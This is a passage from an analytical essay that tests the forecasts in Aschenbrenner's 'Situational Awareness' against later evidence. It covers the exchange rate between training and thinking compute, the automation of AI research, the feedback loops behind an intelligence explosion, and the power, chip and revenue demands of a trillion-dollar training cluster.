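The exchange rate is much less likely to carry over. Jones tested searches of 1 to 512 positions, a range of 2.7 OOMs, so four OOMs lies outside his data even for Hex. Each network's strength also levelled off as its search grew. Jones cautioned that the smooth relationship between compute and strength might be peculiar to Hex, which has simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but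 it cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and search.

Hex also gives search unusual advantages. The program has the exact rules, so it can try any sequence of moves without risk, and every game ends with a clear winner. A researcher testing an idea may have to run an experiment for a week and then debate the result. Some parts of AI research resemble Hex, such as making a program run faster while it still passes its tests. For these, long thinking might improve results at roughly the rate Jones found. A model has much less to check its thinking against when it chooses a research question or interprets an ambiguous result.

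*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) directly supports the idea that more training can substitute for longer thinking in a language model, but it doesn't establish a particular exchange rate. The researchers compared versions of OLMo-2-32B, an open model, saved at different stages of training. They made each version think for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its answers. Versions with more training needed fewer words to solve a given number of grade-school maths problems.

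### What reasoning models gained

In September 2024, three months after the essays appeared, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's models, used it to find the compute that would give o1's score, and divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute.

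Ho and Berg repeated the exercise on two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The estimates ran from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle. They estimated that roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from thinking for longer. About 10% of the benchmarks they looked at showed essentially no improvement, and tests of creative writing and of guessing a photograph's location showed little. They consider the numbers highly uncertain and note that most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, which favours reasoning models.

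One OOM is a large gain from a single innovation, but well short of the three that Aschenbrenner hoped for. The comparison is unfair to him in one respect, because these models did not yet think for nearly four OOMs longer. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens, an increase of 1 to 1.3 OOMs. If thinking accounts for half of a one-OOM gain, it was worth 0.5 OOMs of training. By this rough calculation, one OOM of training was equivalent to 2 to 2.6 OOMs of thinking, about twice as many as in Hex.

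*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) uses a third rate. Ord reads Jones and a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson as showing that a thousandfold increase in thinking matches a hundredfold increase in training. This is a rounded figure for the two studies together, since Jones's Hex rate alone would require only a 225-fold increase in thinking.

| Basis | OOMs of thinking per OOM of training | Worth of four OOMs of thinking |
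|---|---|---|
| Jones, on Hex | 1.2 | 3.3 OOMs of training |
| Ord's reading of two studies | 1.5 | 2.7 OOMs |
| Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models | 2 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

The last row depends heavily on which value in Epoch AI's range is used. If the gain were 100, the top of the range, the rate would be about the same as in Hex, and at the bottom the extra thinking would be worth nothing. All three rows also assume that the rate stays constant over four OOMs.

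Two studies from 2026 suggest that it does not. *GIM* (2026) treats each thinking setting of a model as a separate test-taker and places all of them on one ability scale, measured in logits. Moving from a medium to a high thinking budget raised models' logical reasoning by 0.26 logits on average. In the simplest statistical model of this kind, that gain turns an even chance of answering a question correctly into about 56%. The gain in world knowledge was about half as large. Moving GPT 5.4 Pro from a high budget to the highest one added 0.012 logits, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

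Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five low-cost reasoning models on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and agentic work. The gain from extra computing varied by domain and by how the system chose among its answers. In programming, they reused solutions the models had already written and changed only the method of choosing one. Picking solutions by whether they passed the example tests supplied with each problem raised correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500 and cut costs by 12% to 49%. The value of thinking for longer therefore depends partly on whether good answers are easy to recognise, and answers are easier to check in programming than in most research.

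### Whether the gains can continue

Ord doubts that more reinforcement learning can repeat the first gains from reasoning. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is half the gain, so matching a hundredfold increase in thinking takes a 10,000-fold increase in this kind of training. Ord estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase.

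Developers could afford such increases at first because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that it added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that, by July 2025, the company was spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Further gains would then have to come mainly from longer thinking, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

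Ord and Epoch AI also divide the gains of reasoning models differently. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord credits most of the improvement, rather than half, to longer thinking. He compares models at equal answer lengths. Ho and Berg credit training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained without extended thinking, although its answers in that mode were already two to three times as long as its predecessor's. Ord's method is better for isolating what a model has learned. But reinforcement learning also made the long chains of thought useful, so training deserves some credit for the gains from longer thinking, however they are measured.

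Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. Both points are fair. A thirtyfold increase in answer length matters less if the price per token is dropping quickly, and Ord's rate rests largely on a few charts from one company, mostly for one mathematics competition. His argument supports doubting that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 set a trend more than it supports predicting that gains would stop.

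*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) tries to give unhobbling a yearly rate. It estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, and more than thirtyfold once post-training improvements are included. The difference is a factor of three, or half an OOM a year, which would make unhobbling a trend line like Aschenbrenner's other two. The paper cites Davidson and colleagues, but they measured individual techniques and left the rate of improvement over time to future research. They also thought that some techniques, such as submitting the most common of many answers, might give only one-time gains.

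Adding a third line also risks counting the same progress twice. Epoch AI's guess that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year already includes post-training. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* raises a related worry that comparing models that reason briefly with models that reason at length may be improper, because reasoning can substitute for training.

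### From chatbot to remote worker

Aschenbrenner admits that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale, and he avoids most of these errors by leaving it out of his best guess of about five OOMs. He also leaves it out of his graph of past and future growth (p. 8). He presents it alongside the five OOMs as a qualitative change, from a chatbot to an agent (p. 38).

But his forecast for 2027 depends on that change. He expects a "drop-in remote worker" rather than a cleverer ChatGPT. This agent would join a company, learn how it operates and complete projects that would take a person weeks (p. 37). It requires three advances: taking in the background knowledge that a new employee picks up in the first month, thinking productively for much longer, and using a computer as a person does. Researchers have at least rough conversion rates for longer thinking. For the other two, the essays offer examples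 and an argument that the obstacles look easy to remove.

He also suspects that the base model may not need to be much better than GPT-4 (p. 37). If he is right, the five OOMs do not determine the date. A company could have all the effective compute it needed and still lack a model that remembers last week's work. He accepts that unhobbling might not go as far as he expects, leaving "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers" (p. 41).

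Aschenbrenner expects companies to need a lot of tedious work to fit half-finished agents into their operations, and far less to adopt a complete remote worker. If so, the economic effect could arrive suddenly (p. 38), and modest revenue before then would not be evidence against the progress he forecasts.

The best defence of this step is that Aschenbrenner was right about the direction. In June 2024 he complained that models mostly did not reason before answering and could not use a computer, and he guessed that a little reinforcement learning might fix the first problem. Reasoning models arrived within months, and Ho and Berg think most of those they studied needed less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. Agents followed, and by 2026 leading models commonly had an adjustable thinking budget, and Yang and colleagues could test agentic work alongside mathematics and programming.

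Aschenbrenner made that forecast by asking what held models back and judging how hard each obstacle would be to remove. He could not have made it by extending a straight line on a graph. His success is a good reason to take his judgement about the remaining obstacles seriously, but it is weaker support for a deadline because he gave no rate at which obstacles would be removed. The quick arrival of longer thinking does not show how long it will take to give models long-term memory, which he also found missing (p. 32).

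## From more compute to automated research and superintelligence

The argument from effective compute to superintelligence depends on two more steps. The first is that about five OOMs of effective compute would produce a system that can do an AI researcher's job. The second is that millions of these systems would make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress within a year.

### From test scores to jobs

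Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Aschenbrenner argues that test scores follow compute just as regularly if researchers plot them the right way. For example, OpenAI found a smooth trend over six OOMs on a set of coding problems (p. 19). He also cites how quickly models have improved on tests. GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, and within about a year the best models solved half (p. 15). In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got an A two months later (p. 17).

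Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models now master within months tests that were meant to stay hard for years. One of these tests, CORE-Bench, covers part of a researcher's work by asking a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than deciding which results are worth pursuing, and no scaling law predicts when a model will be able to do all of a researcher's work.

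Aschenbrenner fills this gap by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student (pp. 10–14). This ordinal scale ranks the models but doesn't measure the distance between them. It has only three points, which are unevenly spaced in effective compute. By his figures, GPT-3 was about 2 OOMs beyond GPT-2, and GPT-4 was 2.5 to 4 OOMs beyond GPT-3 once better algorithms are included.

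Aschenbrenner treats the scale as a measure of distance when he remarks that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child (p. 40). At that rate, four more years of AI progress would correspond to a person ageing from 18 to 30. Most 30-year-olds can't do AI research, and those who can have had years of specialised training. The scale therefore doesn't show how far a high-school student is from an AI researcher.

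His better argument is about the job of an AI researcher, which he describes as reading papers, thinking of ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results, all on a computer. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple changes (p. 49). This is a reasonable case that AI research is easier to automate than biology, which needs laboratories, but it is still a judgement about the profession.

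### Kannegieter's objections two years later

In August 2024 Kannegieter rejected the comparison with a high-school student, pointing out that teenagers can drive and can be trusted not to invent court cases, while models could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter but made errors that no teenager would. A single scale of intelligence hides these differences. Aschenbrenner largely agrees that abilities are uneven, and expects models to surpass the best engineers at coding while still having blind spots elsewhere (p. 62). The unevenness weakens his analogy more than his forecast, because a model could be excellent at research without resembling a person of any age.

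Kannegieter also claimed that language models cannot reason. Part of his evidence was ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. That evidence is out of date, because in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model had a verified score of 97.5% on the original version of the test. The forecast depends only on what models can do, even if it is still debatable whether this is reasoning.

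His objection about made-up facts is harder to dismiss. He argued that a research agent would soon be useless if it fabricated even a small share of its work and then built on it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would finish a hundred steps correctly only 37% of the time. An agent that works for weeks must therefore notice and fix its own errors.

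METR's time horizons are the best public evidence on this. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, which would be hard to explain if errors accumulated as badly as Kannegieter feared.

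Hours are also a better unit than school ages, since twenty hours is twice as long as ten. But 16 hours is near the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks, and it is only two working days, while the remote worker in the essays completes projects that take weeks. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a colleague who failed that often would be unreliable.

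Kannegieter also objected that experts rarely write down much of what they know, including, in research, their sense of which experiments are worth running. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions about research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that models can acquire some of that judgement, although a company's test of its own product is weak evidence for a whole profession.

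### A hundred million researchers

The second conversion begins with an estimate of how many automated researchers companies could run in 2027. Aschenbrenner assumes tens of millions of chips equivalent to an Nvidia A100 (p. 50), and his estimate requires about 30 million.

1. At $1 an hour each, 30 million chips provide $30 million worth of computing an hour.
2. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar bought 33,000 tokens and the chips could produce about a trillion an hour.
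3. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour.
4. A trillion divided by 6,000 is about 170 million human-equivalents, which he rounds to 200 million.
5. If companies reserve half the chips for experiments, about 100 million remain.

Aschenbrenner assumes that the best models will cost about as much per token in 2027 as in 2024, because better algorithms will offset their larger size. He also expects them to work faster than people. By one estimate he cites, k³ copies of a model can be exchanged for one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, a company could replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast, which would reduce total output but give each answer sooner.

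The weakest assumption is that a token from a model is worth as much as a token of human thought. Spending at OpenAI offers a check. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At 33,000 tokens to the dollar, $600 buys 20 million tokens. If the assumption held, the median researcher would get 3,300 hours of human thought a day, equivalent to about 140 people thinking around the clock.

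Yet the largest self-reported productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues cite is fourfold. This check is rough, since prices have changed and much of the money pays for text that agents read. Still, it suggests that the calculation estimates the number of tokens far better than the number of researchers they equal. The actual number of agents is also much smaller so far. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

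Aschenbrenner says that the exact number doesn't matter much. Given how weakly he thinks speed depends on it, he is right.

### A decade of progress in a year

Going from a few hundred researchers to hundreds of millions is roughly a millionfold increase. Aschenbrenner expects this to make algorithmic progress ten times faster, an estimate he calls conservative (p. 53). Progress would then rise from half an OOM a year to five, which is the basis for his claim that superintelligence could follow AGI within about a year.

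His figures have a millionfold increase in research effort making progress ten times faster. If the pace of progress is proportional to a power of research effort, that implies an exponent of 1/6, because (10⁶)^(1/6) = 10. Doubling the effort would then speed up progress by 12%, and doubling the pace would take 64 times the effort, so his estimate allows for much of the added effort being wasted. But he has no measurement of the exponent, and the largest increase in research effort he uses as evidence is about tenfold, far short of a millionfold.

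Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power the most serious bottleneck (pp. 56–61), since automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than their human colleagues. But he argues that researchers can test many ideas on small models, and that the original Transformer needed only eight chips for a few days. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Better intuition would reduce it further, and each gain in efficiency would free chips for more tests.

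Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury offered a good counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but a much smaller number of people at AI companies produce most of the frontier advances. If extra researchers were so valuable, academics should contribute more. Perhaps they don't because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner answers that few academics work on the right problems, and that those who do lack the companies' private knowledge. Both explanations are plausible, and the example can't show which is right because academics lack both the compute and the knowledge.

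Recent figures have the same problem. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Its researchers were using coding agents more, but they also had much more compute.

Another bottleneck is work that AI can't yet do. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which is known as Amdahl's law. Even if AI works instantly, automating 70% of research makes it only 3.3 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating at least 90%. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review of that code became the constraint.

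Aschenbrenner accepts the principle but thinks the last tasks will cause a delay of only a couple of years. He sketches a slower schedule in which AI speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27, more than 3 times in 2027/28 and at least 10 times in 2028/29 (pp. 62–63).

The third bottleneck is that ideas get harder to find. "Situational Awareness" estimates that algorithms improved 100-fold in four years while research effort at a leading company grew no more than about tenfold (p. 65). Each order of magnitude of effort therefore produced about two orders of magnitude of progress. If that continued, the gains from each round of automated research would be more than enough to drive the next.

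Those gains may come mostly from the easiest problems. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) start from reports that agents are finding only low-hanging fruit, and compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, automated work can at most double its efficiency.

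### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation. It rates its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4 ("leads"), AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own post notes that the company's models made the ratings.

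The index measures who does the work, so it doesn't show how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In its August risk report, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

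That fits the slower schedule in the essays. By the essays' conversion, doubling the pace would take a 64-fold increase in research effort, so a smaller speed-up isn't evidence against a later explosion. But it does make superintelligence in 2028 look less likely than the later dates on that schedule. Reports from staff are less reliable, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also warns that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

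### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

return to research × effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort each grew roughly threefold a year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The "points" come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15. For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

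With a return of one, the next tenfold gain in efficiency takes ten times as much research effort. If each point of model improvement adds 15% to that effort, compounded continuously, models that are 15 points better multiply it by e^(0.15 × 15), or roughly ten. If each point adds 9%, they multiply it by less than four, and progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate a 9 per cent gain for each point of model improvement. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, over a period in which Anthropic's models improved by 16 points, and ln 4 / 16 is about 0.09. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be strengthening.

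The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Aschenbrenner estimates two OOMs of progress for each OOM of effort, a return of 2, which would halve the required gain. The last column of the table replaces the fourfold gain with a doubling of research speed, slightly more than the speedup Anthropic claimed in August.

| Return to research | Gain needed per point | With a fourfold gain (9% per point) | With a twofold gain (4% per point) |
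|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 2, from Aschenbrenner | 8% | Strong enough | Too weak |

The lower return is more credible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, or 16- to 81-fold over four years, rather than tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also include the chips that researchers use for experiments, which Aschenbrenner leaves out of his calculation.

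Aschenbrenner also argues that his forecast doesn't require progress to sustain itself. Even with diminishing returns, he says, a millionfold increase in effort would bring a one-time gain of many OOMs (p. 66). With a return of one, a millionfold increase in total effort would eventually add six OOMs. But total effort includes compute, which would not grow a millionfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour contributes in proportion to its cost, a millionfold increase in labour raises total effort by (10⁶)^(1/3), or 100-fold, and adds two OOMs before any further help from smarter models. It adds less if researchers can't easily substitute for chips.

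Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. An intelligence explosion that relied on better algorithms while computing power barely grew might therefore miss some of those gains.

Even a successful intelligence explosion might not produce broad superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Progress could be fast in the narrow abilities, where results are easy to check, and slow in the broad ones. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to remove the remaining limits, and he may be right, but faster research doesn't guarantee it.

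Only the growth in effective compute up to 2027 is an extrapolation of measured trends. The claim that an AI system will then be able to do a researcher's job rests on a judgement about what the job requires, and the year-long explosion rests on a model of how research produces progress. In a commentary on their paper, two of its co-authors at METR (2026) identify the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper reports "almost no evidence" on how much research effort each point of capability adds, and AI companies don't publish how much of their research budgets goes to running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting with an inexpensive survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

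## The trillion-dollar cluster

An intelligence explosion would need tens of millions of chips, which companies would have to build, power and pay for. In an essay on this build-out (pp. 75–88), Aschenbrenner extends the trend in training compute to the end of the decade and works out what the largest training cluster would then require.

### The two forecasts

One of his tables covers the largest training cluster (p. 77). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

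| Year | OOMs beyond GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 1 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 2 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 3 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 4 | 100 million | $1 trillion or more | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

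A separate table covers all AI investment worldwide, including the chips that serve customers (p. 80). He assumes this total roughly doubles each year while the largest cluster triples, because he expects a few leading companies to take a growing share of the chips.

| Year | AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Chips, as a share of TSMC's advanced output in 2024 |
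|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

### Checking the arithmetic

In the cluster table, the cost of an H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2022 to $10,000 in 2030. Aschenbrenner attributes this to his assumed 35% annual improvement in computing power per dollar, but a fivefold fall needs an improvement of 22% a year. At 35%, the price would fall elevenfold and the 2030 cluster would cost about $450 billion. He allows for some of this gap, since he expects new power plants to push costs up and says a trillion dollars might buy 4.5 orders of magnitude rather than 4.

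The investment table doesn't show this fall in price. Dividing investment by shipments gives about $20,000 per H100-equivalent in both 2024 and 2028. If computing power per dollar improved by 35% a year, $2 trillion would buy over 300 million H100-equivalents in 2028, three times as many as he lists. The two columns are consistent only if a growing share of the money goes into chip factories and power plants.

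The cost of computing power at the largest sites may have fallen more slowly than Aschenbrenner assumed. Epoch AI estimated that a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capital cost of $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. That matches his figure for 2022, although the site uses Amazon's own chips and may not be typical. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an Epoch AI estimate that chips' performance per dollar improves by 37% a year. If the full cluster cost per H100-equivalent fell in line with that from $50,000, it would be about $14,000 in 2030, and a cluster of 100 million would cost $1.4 trillion.

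Every row of the cluster table uses one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of cooling, networking and storage, so one kilowatt already assumes some improvement (p. 164). Aschenbrenner keeps the figure constant because he expects only limited efficiency gains once chipmakers have finished specialising their chips for AI.

One kilowatt per H100-equivalent is about right for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of capacity for its computing hardware. That is 0.85 kW each, and cooling and other overheads raise it to roughly 1.0 to 1.3 kW.

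For 2030, one kilowatt per H100-equivalent is probably too high. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from August 2024, found that training chips' computing power per watt had grown 1.28-fold a year since 2010. Four more years at that rate would reduce the power needed for 100 million H100-equivalents from 100 GW to about 37 GW.

Construction costs also suggest a lower power figure. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of a data centre for running AI models at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a 100 GW cluster would cost $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy 33 to 40 GW. Aschenbrenner's forecasts for computing power and cost are therefore compatible if the cluster needs less than half the electricity he expected.

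The difference matters because a cluster that drew 100 GW all year would use 876 TWh, about a fifth of the 4,250 TWh of electricity that the United States produces each year. The International Energy Agency projects that all the world's data centres together will use about 945 TWh in 2030.

### Power

Aschenbrenner thinks power is probably the tightest physical limit, since US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build (p. 83). His solution is natural gas (pp. 84–85). The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, around Pennsylvania, produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate 150 GW in ordinary generators or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which also use the waste heat. He estimates that about 1,200 new wells could supply a 100 GW cluster, that 40 rigs could drill them within a year, and that the power plants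 would cost about $100 billion.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 1,200 wells for 100 GW is too low by his own figures. He assumes that a new well produces 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so 1,200 wells would support only 50 to 83 GW, and 100 GW would take 1,440 to 2,400 wells. He also writes in a footnote that two new wells a month would replace the depleted ones, but if each well holds 20 billion cubic feet, 22 to 36 a month would be needed. Neither error rules out the plan, because 40 rigs can drill 120 wells a month.

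Turbines are a more serious problem. Aschenbrenner recognised that generators would be harder to get than gas, but thought companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that lead times for the largest gas turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. At that lead time, a turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive in 2032.

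Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives a much lower power figure for the same four OOMs. Epoch AI concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, will probably be feasible by 2030 and would need about 6 GW. The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a power capacity of 27 MW. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 GW if nothing else changed. Epoch AI then divides by 24, because it expects chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and training runs to last three times as long.

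Aschenbrenner's table includes none of these savings. He scales up the cluster by four OOMs, while Epoch AI scales up the training run. Epoch AI estimates that 100 million H100-equivalents could support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By proportion, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, four OOMs beyond GPT-4, would need about 22 million. The compute trend could therefore reach that level without a trillion-dollar cluster.

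Later estimates are also far below 100 GW. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will likely draw 4 to 16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. If those trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI contributed to all of these figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

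Even a few gigawatts may be hard to find in one place. In 2024 Epoch AI thought single campuses could reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. A company could spread a training run across many sites, which Aschenbrenner mentions as an important uncertainty (p. 77). Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with about 30 GW of that for AI. The best-supplied company might use 26% of the AI share for one run, or about 8 GW, with a full range of 2 to 45 GW. A 100 GW cluster would need more than twice the top of that range, and more than the central projection for all US data centres combined.

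### Chips and packaging

Aschenbrenner expects fewer problems with chips (pp. 85–86). AI chips made up less than 10% of TSMC's advanced production in 2024, so they could take over a lot of capacity from phones and other products. He estimates that TSMC can process 400,000 wafers a month, each holding about 35 H100s. That is 168 million chips a year, more than enough for the trillion-dollar cluster if TSMC made nothing else.

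A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects the processor to its memory. Both were in short supply in 2024. Aschenbrenner thought manufacturers could expand them fairly easily, and Epoch AI also considered them the main limits on chip production at the time. Epoch's central estimate was that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for the largest training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Aschenbrenner's cluster table also gives 100 million.

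The forecast for all AI chips would be harder to meet. Four times TSMC's 2024 capacity would require sixteen new factories of the largest kind, at about $20 billion each. Aschenbrenner expects dozens of these factories and thinks memory, packaging and other costs could bring the total to over $1 trillion.

Chip production has so far grown fast enough to meet the forecast in "Situational Awareness". Its shipment figures imply growth of 1.8- to 2.1-fold a year between 2024 and 2028. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But the largest cluster in the forecast grows about 3.2-fold a year, so it has to take a larger share of the world's chips each year.

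### Whether anyone will pay

Aschenbrenner argues that companies will keep investing as long as each round of spending brings in enough revenue to justify the next (pp. 80–82). OpenAI's annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He extrapolates this six-month doubling and suggests that a company such as Google or Microsoft could reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. At that rate, $2 billion in February 2024 would become $100 billion in December 2026, about six months later than his date. He also applies OpenAI's growth rate to much larger companies with different products.

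To show that AI revenue on this scale is plausible, "Situational Awareness" gives the example of a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paid subscribers buying an AI add-on for $100 a month, which would bring in $140 billion a year. The price is reasonable if the add-on saves an office worker a few hours a month, but employers would have to believe that it does and find a use for the time.

Revenue was well behind spending in early 2026. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach estimated direct AI revenue across the industry at roughly $50 billion to $100 billion a year, enough to cover about 15% of AI-specific capital spending. The whole industry was earning no more than Aschenbrenner had expected a single company to earn a few months later. Dubach's estimate dates from February and will soon be out of date, but most of the money for new data centres was clearly still coming from other businesses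 or from investors.

Aschenbrenner also compares AI with earlier building booms (pp. 82–83). He expects AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. British railway investment between 1841 and 1850 totalled about 40% of a year's GDP, an average of 4% a year. Telecoms companies spent almost $1 trillion in today's money on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001.

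The railways make $1 trillion a year look possible, but they don't support his 2030 figure of $8 trillion, which by the same conversion would be about a quarter of US GDP. His precedents for that share are wartime borrowing and China's investment rate, which covers everything the country builds. He says $10 trillion a year would start to become plausible if AGI greatly increased economic growth, so his 2030 figure partly depends on the earlier steps of his argument.

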